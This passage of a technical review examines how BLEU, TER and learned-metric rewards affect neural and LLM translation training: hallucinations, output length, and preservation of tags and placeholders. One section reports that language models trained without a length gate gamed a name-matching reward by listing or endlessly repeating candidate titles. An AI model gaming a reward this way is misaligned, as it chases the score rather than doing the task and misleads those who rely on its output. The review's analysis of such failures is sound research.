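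BLEU was a poor guide to reductions in hallucinations. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU on the other domains by 1.5 points and reduced hallucinations by two percentage points, while MRT alone raised BLEU by only 0.5 points but reduced hallucinations by six percentage points. The best model still hallucinated in about a quarter of cases, so MRT didn't make any of the models usable on unfamiliar text.

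Wang and Sennrich attributed the improvement to less exposure bias, the problem that likelihood training never shows the model its own mistakes. To test this, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the reference and to an unrelated sentence of the same length. The likelihood model clearly preferred the reference for the first few words, but gave later words in both sentences similar probabilities. Those later probabilities therefore did little to penalize a sentence that had started wrong. MRT widened the gap in probability at those later positions.

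The same explanation fits the effect of searching more widely for a probable translation, because a wider search is more likely to keep a bad beginning that turns out to have a probable continuation. With label smoothing, keeping 50 partial translations at a time instead of four raised the hallucination rate from 33% to 39% after likelihood training and from 26% to 32% after MRT. BLEU fell from 11.2 to 9.4 and from 12.0 to 10.9, respectively.

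If this explanation is right, some of the benefit may come from training on sampled output rather than from the BLEU reward. Wang and Sennrich used only a BLEU-based loss, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Does the reward cause the gains?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English model with REINFORCE. With a reward based on BLEU, the test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, which gave the model no information about quality, and the score rose to 30.72.

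A constant reward can change a model even though its average update is zero, because the individual updates are not zero. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9. Sampling that word raises its raw score by an amount proportional to 0.1, while sampling any other word lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but nine updates out of ten raise the score. Training samples each context only a few times, so words that were already likely tend to become more likely.

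Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, and argued that it may account for some of the reported gains. Earlier research on text generation had found that sharpening a model's probabilities could match the gains of more elaborate training. In their own model, training on the BLEU reward reduced the average entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, from 3.45 to 2.82. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, which normally helps REINFORCE, stopped the model from learning. This would be expected if the gain came from always-positive rewards raising the probability of whatever the model sampled.

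They also simulated how long REINFORCE takes to correct a wrong choice of word. The best word earned a reward of 2, the other leading candidates earned 1, and all remaining words earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best word rose to first place only if it had started in second. In their real translation model, when the reference word was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time. This suggests that REINFORCE mostly corrects errors where the right word was already ranked close to first.

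Their objection to MRT is mathematical. MRT rescales the probabilities over a sampled set, and Choshen and colleagues proved with a small example that this can lead to the wrong answer. There are three possible outputs, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. A single parameter θ sets their probabilities to θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ², so the expected reward is

R(θ) = θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²) = 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ²

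The expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25, but MRT with two samples at a time settles at about 0.295, so the method doesn't maximise the expected reward in general. The loss in this example is tiny (0.5605 instead of 0.5625), and the proof doesn't show how large it would be for a real translation model.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test with two starting models. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning and evaluated on German–English talks. One had already been trained on the same talks, while the other had been trained on different data and had to adapt.

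| Training on the talks | BLEU, model trained on talks | BLEU, model from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward with baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward brought no notable gain in either situation. For the model from another domain, BLEU rewards added up to 6.7 points, while the constant reward increased peakiness more than any other method tested, so peakiness alone can't explain the improvements there. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggested that the constant reward had looked as good as BLEU in the earlier study because a model has little left to learn from data like its own, so the BLEU reward had little to add.

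They also found that the result depends on how the reward is scaled and how much the program explores, meaning how often it samples less likely words. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline added almost two BLEU points for the model from another domain. More exploration lifted more reference words out of the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had feared was nearly impossible. But the model from another domain scored higher with less exploration than usual (23.82) than with more (21.58).

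The reply shows that the reward can matter a great deal, but not that it caused the 0.42-point gain in the earlier study, which used different data and software. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success only in BLEU, so their experiment does not show whether readers would have preferred the adapted translations.

The last row of the table shows a practical problem with training on BLEU. Ordinary likelihood training on the talks reached 29.38, 2.3 points more than MRT. Computing BLEU requires a reference translation, so a developer who can train on BLEU can also train on the reference directly. Kiegeland and Kreutzer saw the main promise of reinforcement learning in cases where feedback is available but reference translations are not, and BLEU cannot provide the feedback in those cases.

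### BLEU rewards in language models

These older experiments used models built only for translation. In 2025, two studies used GRPO to train general-purpose language models and compared BLEU with learned metrics as rewards.

Feng and colleagues compared BLEU, the reference-free CometKiwi and the sum of the two as rewards. They also evaluated the results with XCOMET, a learned metric not used in training. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

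| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

The BLEU reward raised BLEU by more than five points for translation into English, but lowered both learned metrics, CometKiwi and XCOMET, by almost three. For translation into Chinese, it raised BLEU by nine points and the learned metrics by only about one point or less. The 3-billion-parameter model started out weaker, with a BLEU of 14.26 into English, and the same reward improved all three of its scores in that direction. Into Chinese, its CometKiwi score rose and its XCOMET score fell. So BLEU training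 doesn't always lower the learned metrics, and the best result again came from a weaker starting point.

The CometKiwi reward had the reverse side effect, reducing BLEU from 31.14 to 23.07 for translation into Chinese. Feng and colleagues described the difference as one of style, with the BLEU reward producing more literal translations and the CometKiwi reward freer ones. The BLEU-trained model also did worse on three language pairs absent from its training, averaging 76.59 on XCOMET compared with 82.43 for the model trained on CometKiwi.

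In *TAT-R1*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding BLEU to a reward based on COMET-22. BLEU rose from 22.32 to 25.08 for Chinese-to-English translation, while CometKiwi fell from 77.51 to 75.83 and XCOMET from 88.59 to 87.62. The pattern was the same for English-to-Chinese and English-to-German. They also reported an "apparent degradation in translation fluency", based on sample outputs, not ratings.

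Their alternative reward used software that matches source words with their translations, and mainly rewarded the model for translating nouns as the reference did. Nouns vary less between good translations than sentence structure does. With this reward added to COMET-22 in place of BLEU, the Chinese–English model scored 24.40 BLEU and 77.20 CometKiwi. It kept three-quarters of the BLEU gain from the BLEU reward, with less than a fifth of the CometKiwi loss. This suggests that the BLEU reward causes trouble by pushing the model to copy the reference's structure and incidental wording.

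Reference quality may matter too. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with likelihood training, its English–Chinese scores fell slightly on XCOMET and by almost four points on BLEU. They blamed noise in the data and noted that some references were no better than what the model already produced. The same concern applies to a BLEU reward, which penalizes every departure from the reference. Reference quality would also help explain why weak models gain most, since almost any human reference is better than their output.

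The two studies draw different conclusions from similar numbers. Feng and colleagues also found that adding BLEU to the CometKiwi reward lowered the CometKiwi score, by 0.85 points into English and 2.64 into Chinese. Yet they recommended the mixture as the best balance, while Li and colleagues treated such a loss as a reason to avoid BLEU. Feng and colleagues' recommendation depends partly on averaging the three scores. Into Chinese, the mixture averages 62.25 and CometKiwi alone averages 58.17, but the whole advantage comes from BLEU, because the mixture scores lower on both learned metrics. This average treats one point of BLEU as equal to one point of a learned metric, for no particular reason.

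Scores from the learned metrics don't show which translations are better either. XCOMET and CometKiwi belong to the same family as COMET-22, so they are likely to favour a model trained on a related metric. In the 2025 WMT results, BLEU agreed with human ratings slightly more closely than COMET-22 did, though this may not hold for systems trained to raise either score. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues collected human ratings, so their experiments show how the choice of reward changes the scores, but not which translations people would prefer.

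## Why do outputs become too short or too long?

BLEU and TER both penalize translations of the wrong length. BLEU penalizes a large omission more than an addition of the same size, while TER penalizes both equally. A model can often lower its expected TER by leaving out a phrase it is unsure of. In experiments, tuning on sentence-level BLEU tended to produce output slightly shorter than the references. The clearest cases of extremely long output came instead from a flaw in one tuning algorithm and from a reward that checked only whether a name appeared.

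### The cost of missing and extra words

Suppose the reference has 20 words and a system outputs only the first ten. Every n-gram in this output matches, so all four precisions are 1 and BLEU equals the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 20/10), or 0.368. Another system outputs all 20 words followed by ten wrong ones. It has no brevity penalty, but its precisions fall to 20/30, 19/29, 18/28 and 17/27, and BLEU is 0.648. TER is 0.5 in both cases, because the short output needs ten insertions and the long one needs ten deletions.

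| Words missing from the end, or added there | BLEU if missing | BLEU if added | TER in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.787 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.648 | 0.50 |

When the output is one word too short or one word too long, the two BLEU scores agree to three decimal places. They differ noticeably only for larger errors, because the brevity penalty factor shrinks exponentially as output gets shorter, while added words lower the precisions more gradually. BLEU therefore heavily penalizes output that breaks off halfway.

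The difference also affects training. In a GRPO group of just the ten-word and the thirty-word output, a BLEU reward would give the longer one an advantage of +1 and the shorter one −1. A TER reward would give both an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

A chrF reward would favour the longer output even more, because chrF weights recall more than precision. If all words are the same length and the added words match nothing, chrF is about 0.56 for the half translation and 0.91 for the one with ten extra words.

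### Why TER favours leaving out a doubtful phrase

These examples assume that the model can produce the right words. In practice, its best translation of a phrase is often uncertain, and it has to include or omit that translation without access to the reference.

Suppose a model has translated most of a sentence in 16 words and has a four-word guess for the final phrase. The reference may contain exactly those four words or four different ones. It may also have nothing there, because the translator dropped the phrase or expressed its meaning earlier in the sentence. For the BLEU scores below, assume that ten of the other 16 words match the reference, as a run of five, two pairs and a single word.

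| The reference has | Edits for the phrase if left out | Edits if included | BLEU if left out | BLEU if included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four words | 4 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.357 |
| Four different words | 4 | 4 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 0.301 | 0.236 |

If a model guesses a four-word phrase and the reference has four different words there, TER counts four substitutions, the same number of edits as the four insertions needed if the model leaves the phrase out. Including the guess therefore lowers the expected number of edits only if an exact match is more likely than a reference with nothing there. For example, if the reference has the same phrase with 20% probability, four different words with 50%, and nothing with 30%, including the phrase takes 3.2 edits on average and leaving it out takes 2.8. TER training would then push the model to leave the phrase out, even though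 the reference has something there 70% of the time. A guess longer than the reference's phrase favors omission even more, because each extra word has to be deleted.

With the same probabilities, the average BLEU is slightly higher if the model includes the phrase (0.260) than if it leaves it out (0.255). Four matching words raise BLEU a lot when the rest of the sentence matches poorly, and four wrong words barely lower it when the output would otherwise be too short, because the smaller brevity penalty makes up for the lower precisions.

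But this depends on the rest of the sentence. If all the other 16 words matched, the averages would be 0.826 with the phrase and 0.845 without it, so BLEU would also favour leaving it out. Even under BLEU, then, a model is more likely to gain from omitting doubtful phrases if its wording is already close to the references.

### How long outputs hide short ones in corpus BLEU

Corpus BLEU computes its brevity penalty from total lengths, so a long output can offset a short one. Suppose a test set has two segments with 20-word references. For the first segment, the system outputs half of the reference, and for the second, the whole reference followed by ten wrong words. Both the outputs and the references total 40 words, so there is no brevity penalty. The pooled precisions are 30/40, 28/38, 26/36 and 24/34, and corpus BLEU is 0.729. The average of the two sentence scores is 0.508.

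TER doesn't have this problem, because deletions in one segment don't cancel insertions in another. Correcting 40 words takes 20 edits, so the corpus TER is still 0.5.

Researchers often report the length ratio, the total length of the outputs divided by that of the references. In this example the ratio is exactly 1, although one translation lacks half its content and the other is 50% too long. A ratio far from 1 shows that something is wrong, but length errors in individual translations can cancel out and leave the ratio at 1.

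### Tuning on sentence-level BLEU

The most detailed evidence on length comes from the statistical systems that preceded neural ones. Developers had noticed that one tuning method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), tended to produce short translations. PRO takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the system's weights to rank the candidate with the higher sentence-level BLEU first. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated whether PRO or sentence-level BLEU caused the short output.

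Nakov and colleagues compared PRO with minimum error rate training (MERT), which uses corpus BLEU, and with MIRA, which updates the weights one sentence at a time. MIRA normally computes BLEU for each sentence together with the system's recent output, so its score is close to corpus BLEU. They also swapped the scores, giving PRO a corpus-like BLEU and MIRA the sentence-level one. They used two Arabic–English datasets, one from the NIST evaluations with four references per sentence and one of recorded talks with a single reference. The table gives length ratios on the tuning data, averaged over three runs.

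| Method and score | NIST | Talks | Talks, tuning and test sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, sentence BLEU | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MIRA, sentence BLEU | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO, corpus-like BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, corpus-like BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

Sentence-level BLEU shortened the output with either algorithm, so the score is the main cause. On the talks, however, PRO's output was clearly shorter than MIRA's when both were trained on the same score. Nakov and colleagues concluded that PRO's way of selecting pairs probably also adds some bias.

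"Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations" traces part of the problem of short outputs to smoothing. Its version of sentence-level BLEU adds one to both the number of matches and the total for every n, which raises the precision of short outputs more than that of long ones. If neither output has a matching four-word sequence, a ten-word output gets a smoothed precision of 1/8 and a 20-word output gets 1/18. Smoothing doesn't change the brevity penalty, so the penalty no longer fully offsets the advantage of being short.

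The other part comes from scoring each sentence separately. A sentence that is slightly longer than its reference loses BLEU, even if the extra length would help a corpus that is too short overall. If each sentence therefore stays slightly short, the shortfalls add up across the corpus.

PRO did optimize the score it was tuned on, sentence BLEU. On the tuning data, its output had a higher average sentence BLEU than the output of PRO with corpus-like BLEU (32.03 compared with 31.50 on the talks, for example) but a lower corpus BLEU.

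### The same score can lengthen neural output

Neural models search for a probable translation, which favours short ones because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, measured this effect on Japanese–English scientific papers. After likelihood training, the output of seven models was 88.5% to 92.1% as long as the references. Minimum risk training (MRT) on smoothed sentence-level BLEU raised the range to 97.3–99.2%.

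These results broadly fit those of Nakov and colleagues, since training on sentence-level BLEU left the output slightly short in both cases. It lengthened output that had been about 10% too short, and in the statistical systems it led to output a few percent shorter than the references. The systems and languages differ too much to say that the score always leads to the same length ratio.

Neubig's experiment also shows that much of the improvement in BLEU came from length. He tried a word penalty, which despite its name rewards longer translations. The search multiplies each candidate's probability by e^λ for every word, a factor of about 2.2 at his setting of λ = 0.8. Without any further training, this brought the lengths to between 97.9% and 100.9% of the references and raised BLEU by 1.6 points on average. That is over 60% of the 2.6 points that MRT gained without a word penalty, so a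 comparison that doesn't correct for length can make training on BLEU look more useful than it is.

MRT on BLEU doesn't always correct short output. For long Chinese sentences, Shen and colleagues found that both their likelihood model and their BLEU-trained model produced much shorter translations than the statistical system Moses. The BLEU-trained model also translated worse on sentences longer than 60 words. They attributed the short output to their training data, which had no sentences longer than 50 words. A model trained without long sentences rarely samples a long translation, so MRT has few to reinforce.

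### Training on TER

Shen and colleagues also trained models on other scores and evaluated them on their Chinese–English validation data. The table below includes NIST, a score related to BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences and also penalises short output.

| Training | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| MRT on sentence BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
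| MRT on sentence TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| MRT on sentence NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on TER improved TER by seven points, but BLEU fell slightly and NIST fell by more than a quarter. Short output would explain this pattern. If the model learned to leave out doubtful words, its output would need fewer edits, but BLEU and NIST would both penalise it for being too short. This is an inference, since Shen and colleagues reported no output lengths for the TER-trained model.

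Shorter output alone could explain why the TER-trained model scored 30.14 BLEU and the BLEU-trained one 36.71, if the TER-trained model's output were roughly 84% as long as the references. This estimate assumes that both models had the same n-gram precisions and that the BLEU-trained model had no brevity penalty. The true length could be quite different, because omitting doubtful words would probably raise the precisions. A model could also score lower on BLEU and NIST without producing shorter output, for instance by getting common words right and rarer ones wrong.

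The model trained on BLEU had a slightly lower TER than the one trained on TER. Shen and colleagues suggested this might be because the loss was computed on single sentences, while the evaluation covered the whole corpus. With no reason to prefer TER as a training target, they used BLEU by default.

Earlier results on statistical systems also favoured BLEU. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned a system on BLEU, TER, NIST and METEOR, a metric that emphasises recall. They then evaluated each version on the other metrics and with human judges. Tuning on the metric used for testing was generally important, but tuning on BLEU gave the most robust results across the evaluations. This supports training on BLEU, although it doesn't show that TER did worse because of length.

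### When output becomes far too long

BLEU gives overlong output a low score, but a training method that uses those scores badly can still produce it. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013), Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel tuned PRO on only the longer half of their sentences. They expected this to reduce PRO's bias towards short output, because smoothing matters less in long sentences. Instead, test BLEU fell by about three points, and the system began to produce candidates several times as long as the references.

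PRO alternates between translating the tuning data and adjusting the weights. In the first round, the better candidate in each pair was on average slightly longer than the worse one (45.2 words compared with 44.6), so PRO adjusted the weights to favour longer translations. The adjustment went too far, and the worse candidates averaged 70.5 words in the second round and 261 in the third, compared with about 53 in the references. Their average BLEU fell from 37.6 to 14.5 and then to 2.2 on the scale of 0 to 100.

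PRO couldn't recover, because it keeps the candidates from all earlier rounds and trains on the pairs with the largest differences in BLEU. A very long, nonsensical candidate differs greatly from any reasonable translation, so such pairs soon dominated the training data. The system learned little from them about choosing between two reasonable translations, and its weights swung from round to round.

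Nakov and colleagues attributed the failure to PRO rather than to sentence-level BLEU. When both methods were tuned with that score on the same long sentences, MIRA reached a test BLEU of 47.59 and PRO reached 44.57. Excluding pairs whose lengths differed by more than ten words raised PRO to 47.99, and choosing pairs at random worked almost as well. GRPO normally doesn't accumulate old candidates, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way.

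Some scores do reward length directly. Nakov and colleagues mention that tuning on recall-oriented metrics such as METEOR can make translations extremely wordy. A more recent example comes from Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Cross-Cultural Entity Translation*. They trained language models to translate the names of books, films, songs and similar things as people in the target culture know them. Their method, EA-RLVR, doesn't use BLEU or TER. A program looks for any accepted form of the name in the translation, after removing accents and differences in capitalisation, and computes the reward

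R = F × L × (0.2 + M)

M, F and L are each either 0 or 1. M is 1 if the translation contains an accepted name, F is 1 if the response has the required format (a section of reasoning followed by the translation), and L is 1 if the translation is at most twice as long as the average reference. The reward is 0 if either F or L is 0. Otherwise, it is 1.2 if the translation contains an accepted name and 0.2 if it doesn't.

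Without the length gate, the best strategy is to list many names. Before training, the smaller of the two main models got the name right about 20% of the time. Suppose it has four candidate names, each with a 20% chance of being right, and only one can be right. The expected reward is 0.4 for giving one name and 1.0 for listing all four.

Zhou and colleagues observed this behaviour in two versions of their method without the length gate, one that kept the format gate and one that used a looser format rule. Response length grew out of control, and the models listed or repeated candidate names. Asked to translate "Sunday Cont." into Chinese, one model proposed title after title and never stopped. Both versions earned more reward than the full method, and the version with the looser format rule earned the most, although its output deteriorated first. With both gates, response length stayed stable.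 Zhou and colleagues show these results only as training curves, without exact numbers.

The length gate can still be exploited. With a 20-word reference, a translation can have 40 words, which is enough for several extra names. The gate also sets no minimum length, so a response consisting only of the right name would earn the full 1.2. The models evidently didn't generally do this, because the smaller model's average chrF on the test set for names rose from 56.07 to 59.86, and bare names would have lowered it sharply.

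A BLEU or TER reward gives a model much less reason to list alternatives, because adding 40 wrong words to a perfect 20-word translation lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.316 and raises TER from 0 to 2. The EA-RLVR result shows that language models can exploit a reward that doesn't count extra words, but it isn't direct evidence about BLEU or TER. PRO's overlong candidates aren't direct evidence either, since they came from a statistical system. For a language model trained on BLEU or TER, the calculations suggest that output slightly too short is a greater risk than output far too long. This doesn't extend to quality estimation (QE) rewards, which have no reference to limit the length.

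### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to correct the smoothing. Nakov and colleagues added one to the reference length in the brevity penalty, to match the one they added to the n-gram counts. PRO's length ratio on the tuning data rose from 0.981 to 0.988 for NIST, from 0.958 to 0.987 for the talks, and from 0.952 to 0.991 with the tuning and test sets of talks swapped. Test BLEU improved by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points respectively.

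A stronger correction can make output too long. Nakov and colleagues also removed the upper limit of 1 on the brevity penalty, so that output longer than the reference earned a bonus. This raised test BLEU by 0.36 points on NIST, where the output was still slightly short. On the talks, however, the length ratio rose to 1.024 and test BLEU fell by 0.71 points. They therefore advised developers to try several corrections and choose the one that brings the length ratio on the tuning data closest to 1.

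Another option is to compute the reward over more than one sentence. MIRA usually does this even when it updates on single sentences. It keeps running totals of matches and lengths from recent output, adds the new translation's counts, and computes BLEU from the sums. If recent output has been too short, a longer translation scores better than it would alone. In the PRO experiments, a score of this kind brought the length ratio on the tuning data to 1.000. MRT or GRPO could use the same calculation, but as with corpus BLEU, a translation with too many words could make up for one with too few. The reward could therefore correct a small, general length bias, but it would be less suited to preventing occasional large omissions.

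A word penalty needs no training, but it applies the same value to every sentence. With λ = 0.8, one of Neubig's models produced output that was 0.9% too long, while another's was 2.1% too short. The penalty also improves the scores of longer candidates, whether the extra words translate missing content or only pad the sentence.

All of these corrections depend on the text used to set them. In two of three Arabic–English test sets described by Nakov and colleagues, the source had about 1.25 times as many words as the reference, but in the third the ratio was only 1.18. A system tuned on one of the first two produced translations that were too long for the third, even with standard PRO, which is biased towards short output.

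## What happens to tags and placeholders?

BLEU and TER at least partly penalize output of the wrong length, but they can miss damaged markup altogether, especially if a script removes the tags before scoring. Measures designed for markup detect more of the damage, but the most common ones don't detect misplaced tags or altered placeholders.

### What has to survive

Web pages, software manuals and program messages contain code as well as text. Inline tags such as `<b>` and `</b>` surround words that should appear in bold, form a link or name a button. Other tags nest paragraphs inside sections and sections inside documents. Placeholders such as `%s` mark where a program will insert a name or number, and links contain web addresses. A translator has to leave this code unchanged while moving inline tags and placeholders to where the target language needs them. In *Hy-MT2* (2026), Tencent therefore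 instructs its translation models to translate only the text a user will see and never to alter tags, keys or placeholders.

A small error in a tag or placeholder can have large effects. XML, a common format for software documentation, requires a closing tag for every opening tag, and a standard parser rejects the whole document if one is missing. A web browser will still display a page with a missing `</b>`, but the rest of the page may be in bold. If a placeholder's name changes, the program can't find it and may show the user raw code.

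Formatting damage is common in long files. *Towards Bridging Language Gaps in OSS with LLM-Driven Documentation Translation* (2025) tested older versions of ChatGPT and Claude on 50 README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Bold text was inconsistent in 34% of the translated files, italics disappeared in 32%, and headers changed in 22%. The models preserved links less well in larger files (correlation −0.70).

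### One tagged sentence

Suppose a German program asks its users to confirm a deletion, and the English reference is

`To delete {anzahl} files click <b>Remove</b> and then confirm your choice in the new window that opens on the screen`

The program replaces `{anzahl}`, German for "number", with a figure, so the placeholder must keep its German name. If each tag and the placeholder count as one word, the reference has 22 words. The table shows the scores of five outputs that each differ from the reference in one respect.

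| Change | TER | BLEU | TER, tags removed | BLEU, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `</b>` dropped | 0.045 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tags dropped | 0.091 | 0.786 | 0 | 1 |
| `</b>` moved to after "then" | 0.045 | 0.814 | 0 | 1 |
| `{anzahl}` translated as `{number}` | 0.045 | 0.887 | 0.050 | 0.874 |
| "choice" replaced by "selection" | 0.045 | 0.873 | 0.050 | 0.858 |

Only the last change, the synonym, is harmless. TER gives it the same score as three of the damaged outputs because each needs one edit. BLEU ranks it slightly below the output with the missing tag and the one with the translated placeholder. If the script removes the tags before scoring, all three outputs with damaged tags get perfect scores, and the synonym ranks last.

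In a GRPO group of the four one-edit outputs, a TER reward would give each an advantage of zero. A BLEU reward on the tagged text would give +0.88 to the translated placeholder, +0.45 to the missing tag, +0.37 to the synonym and −1.70 to the moved tag. The model would learn not to move tags, but it would also learn to translate placeholders. If the group also included a perfect output, all four would score below average, but sampled translations rarely match the reference word for word.

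How much a lost tag matters also depends on how much markup the text contains. *CzechDocs* (Jon and Bojar, 2026) is a collection of documents for foreigners living in Czechia. Its segments average 4.5 words, and 90% contain at least one tag. Jon and Bojar translated some of the documents with OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano and computed BLEU with and without the tags. When they prompted the model only to translate, BLEU was 25.4 with tags and 54.6 without. When they also told it to transfer the markup, the score with tags rose by 62 points to 87.8, but the score without them rose by less than one point, to 55.4.

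In text like this, BLEU with tags is sensitive to markup, but it depends so much on the tags that it can reach 87.8 when the words alone score 55.4. A model trained on it would probably learn mostly to copy tags.

### Measures made for markup

Hashimoto, Buschiazzo and colleagues (2020), in *A High-Quality Multilingual Dataset for Structured Documentation Translation*, proposed three measures of markup. They built a dataset from the online help pages of a large software platform, with about 100,000 segments for each language pair, and evaluated translations in these ways:

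- XML accuracy, which later work calls XML-Validity, is the share of outputs that a parser accepts as well-formed XML.
- XML-Match is the share of outputs with exactly the same XML structure as the reference.
- XML-BLEU splits the output and the reference at the tags and compares the pieces one by one. If the structures don't match, it treats the output as empty.

They also reported BLEU with all tags removed, and used that score to choose the best version of each model. Applied to the tagged sentence, their three measures give these results:

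| Change | Valid XML | XML-Match | XML-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `</b>` dropped | no | no | 0 |
| Both tags dropped | yes | no | 0 |
| `</b>` moved to after "then" | yes | yes | 0.927 |
| `{anzahl}` translated as `{number}` | yes | yes | 0.868 |
| "choice" replaced by "selection" | yes | yes | 0.825 |

XML-Match detects both kinds of missing tags but not the moved tag, because the output still contains one bold element in the same place in the structure. It also misses the translated placeholder, which an XML parser treats as ordinary text. The moved tag and the translated placeholder both lower XML-BLEU, but again by less than the synonym does.

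Misplaced tags seem to have been a real problem for Finnish. In the English–Finnish test set, 99.65% of outputs matched the reference's XML structure, but professional translators who checked 500 of them found formatting errors in 10.6%. Only about a quarter of the segments in the dataset contain inline tags, so if the errors occurred only there, they affected roughly 40% of the tagged outputs. For French, German and Japanese, translators found formatting errors in at most 1% of outputs. Finnish was also the only language for which training on tagged text clearly lowered BLEU on the words alone, from 43.97 to 42.84.

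The high XML-Match scores came partly from rules that restricted the search for a translation. The model could open only source tags it had not yet used. It could close only the most recently opened tag, and it could not end the sentence until it had opened and closed every tag. For English–Japanese, these rules raised XML-Match from 98.10% to 99.55%. They guarantee little about where each tag goes, which still depends on the model's predictions. Hashimoto and colleagues had also removed attributes, such as link addresses, from the tags, so their results don't show whether links survive.

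Other formats have similar pass/fail tests. *LaTeXTrans* (2025) describes a system for translating documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and reports that 97% of projects translated from English to Chinese still compiled. A project can compile with some of its formatting missing or misplaced, so human raters also checked how well the system preserved the format.

### Translating without the tags

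An older method keeps markup away from the translation model. One program removes the tags, the model translates the plain text, and a second program puts the tags back by matching translated words to source words. Joanis, Stewart and colleagues (2013), in *Transferring Markup Tags in Statistical Machine Translation*, developed a version of this for professionals who revise machine translations. They argued that the neglect of such practical matters was one reason translators resisted the technology. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2021), in *Automatic Bilingual Markup Transfer*, treated reinserting the tags as a separate task, in which a program places the tags from a source sentence into a fixed translation.

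This step can fail even if the translation is perfect. Unbabel's *Markup tags overview*, a help page for translators, gives the example "[1]I'm[/1] Rodolphe". A French version reads "[1]Je[/1] m'appelle Rodolphe", but the tags should enclose "Je m'appelle", since the whole phrase corresponds to "I'm". An alignment program that links "I'm" only to "Je" would make this mistake.

Jon and Bojar compared this method with prompting the model to keep the tags. For gpt-4.1-nano, reinsertion reached a BLEU of 89.0 on tagged text, slightly above the 87.8 from prompting. On text without tags, it scored 50.4, against 55.4 for prompting. The same model's plain-text output scored 55.7 without reinsertion, so reinsertion probably changed some of the words or the spacing between them.

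A model that never sees tags can't learn to drop them, so training it on BLEU affects markup only indirectly. If the model learns to leave out doubtful phrases, the tags around those phrases have no words to enclose. Freer translations may also be harder to align with the source.

### Rewarding structure directly

In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with rewards for preserving markup. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used documentation from the software company SAP in English, Chinese and Japanese. The documents averaged 27 XML elements, nested about seven levels deep. For each language pair, they trained on 100 document pairs and tested on 190.

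The FormatRL method has two stages. The first is likelihood training on the 100 real pairs and up to 400 synthetic ones, which OpenAI's GPT-4o created by adding tags to existing translations. The second uses GRPO with eight sampled translations per document and a KL penalty.

They designed two rewards for the second stage. Both treat a document as a tree, in which each element is a node and the elements inside it are its branches. TreeSim compares only the structure:

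TreeSim = 1 − edit distance / nodes in the larger tree

The edit distance is the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or relabel in order to turn the output's tree into the reference's. In a document with 18 nodes, the median in the test data, losing one pair of bold tags gives a TreeSim of 17/18, or 0.944, but an XML-Match of zero. Output that is not valid XML gets −0.1.

Node-chrF also takes the words into account. It goes through both trees in the same order, pairs up the nodes, and averages over the N pairs:

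Node-chrF = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ × chrFᵢ

For each pair, m is 1 if the tags are the same and 0 if they differ, and chrF compares the text directly inside the two nodes. A missing node misaligns all later pairs, so an error near the beginning can greatly lower the score. Song and colleagues give the example of a short document that scored 16.89 out of 100. It would have scored 52.92 after 3.5 edits to its structure, counting a wrong tag name as half an edit.

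The main results use TreeSim as the reward. The first column shows results for the same model without further training, prompted with up to five example documents. Content-BLEU is BLEU on the text with all markup removed.

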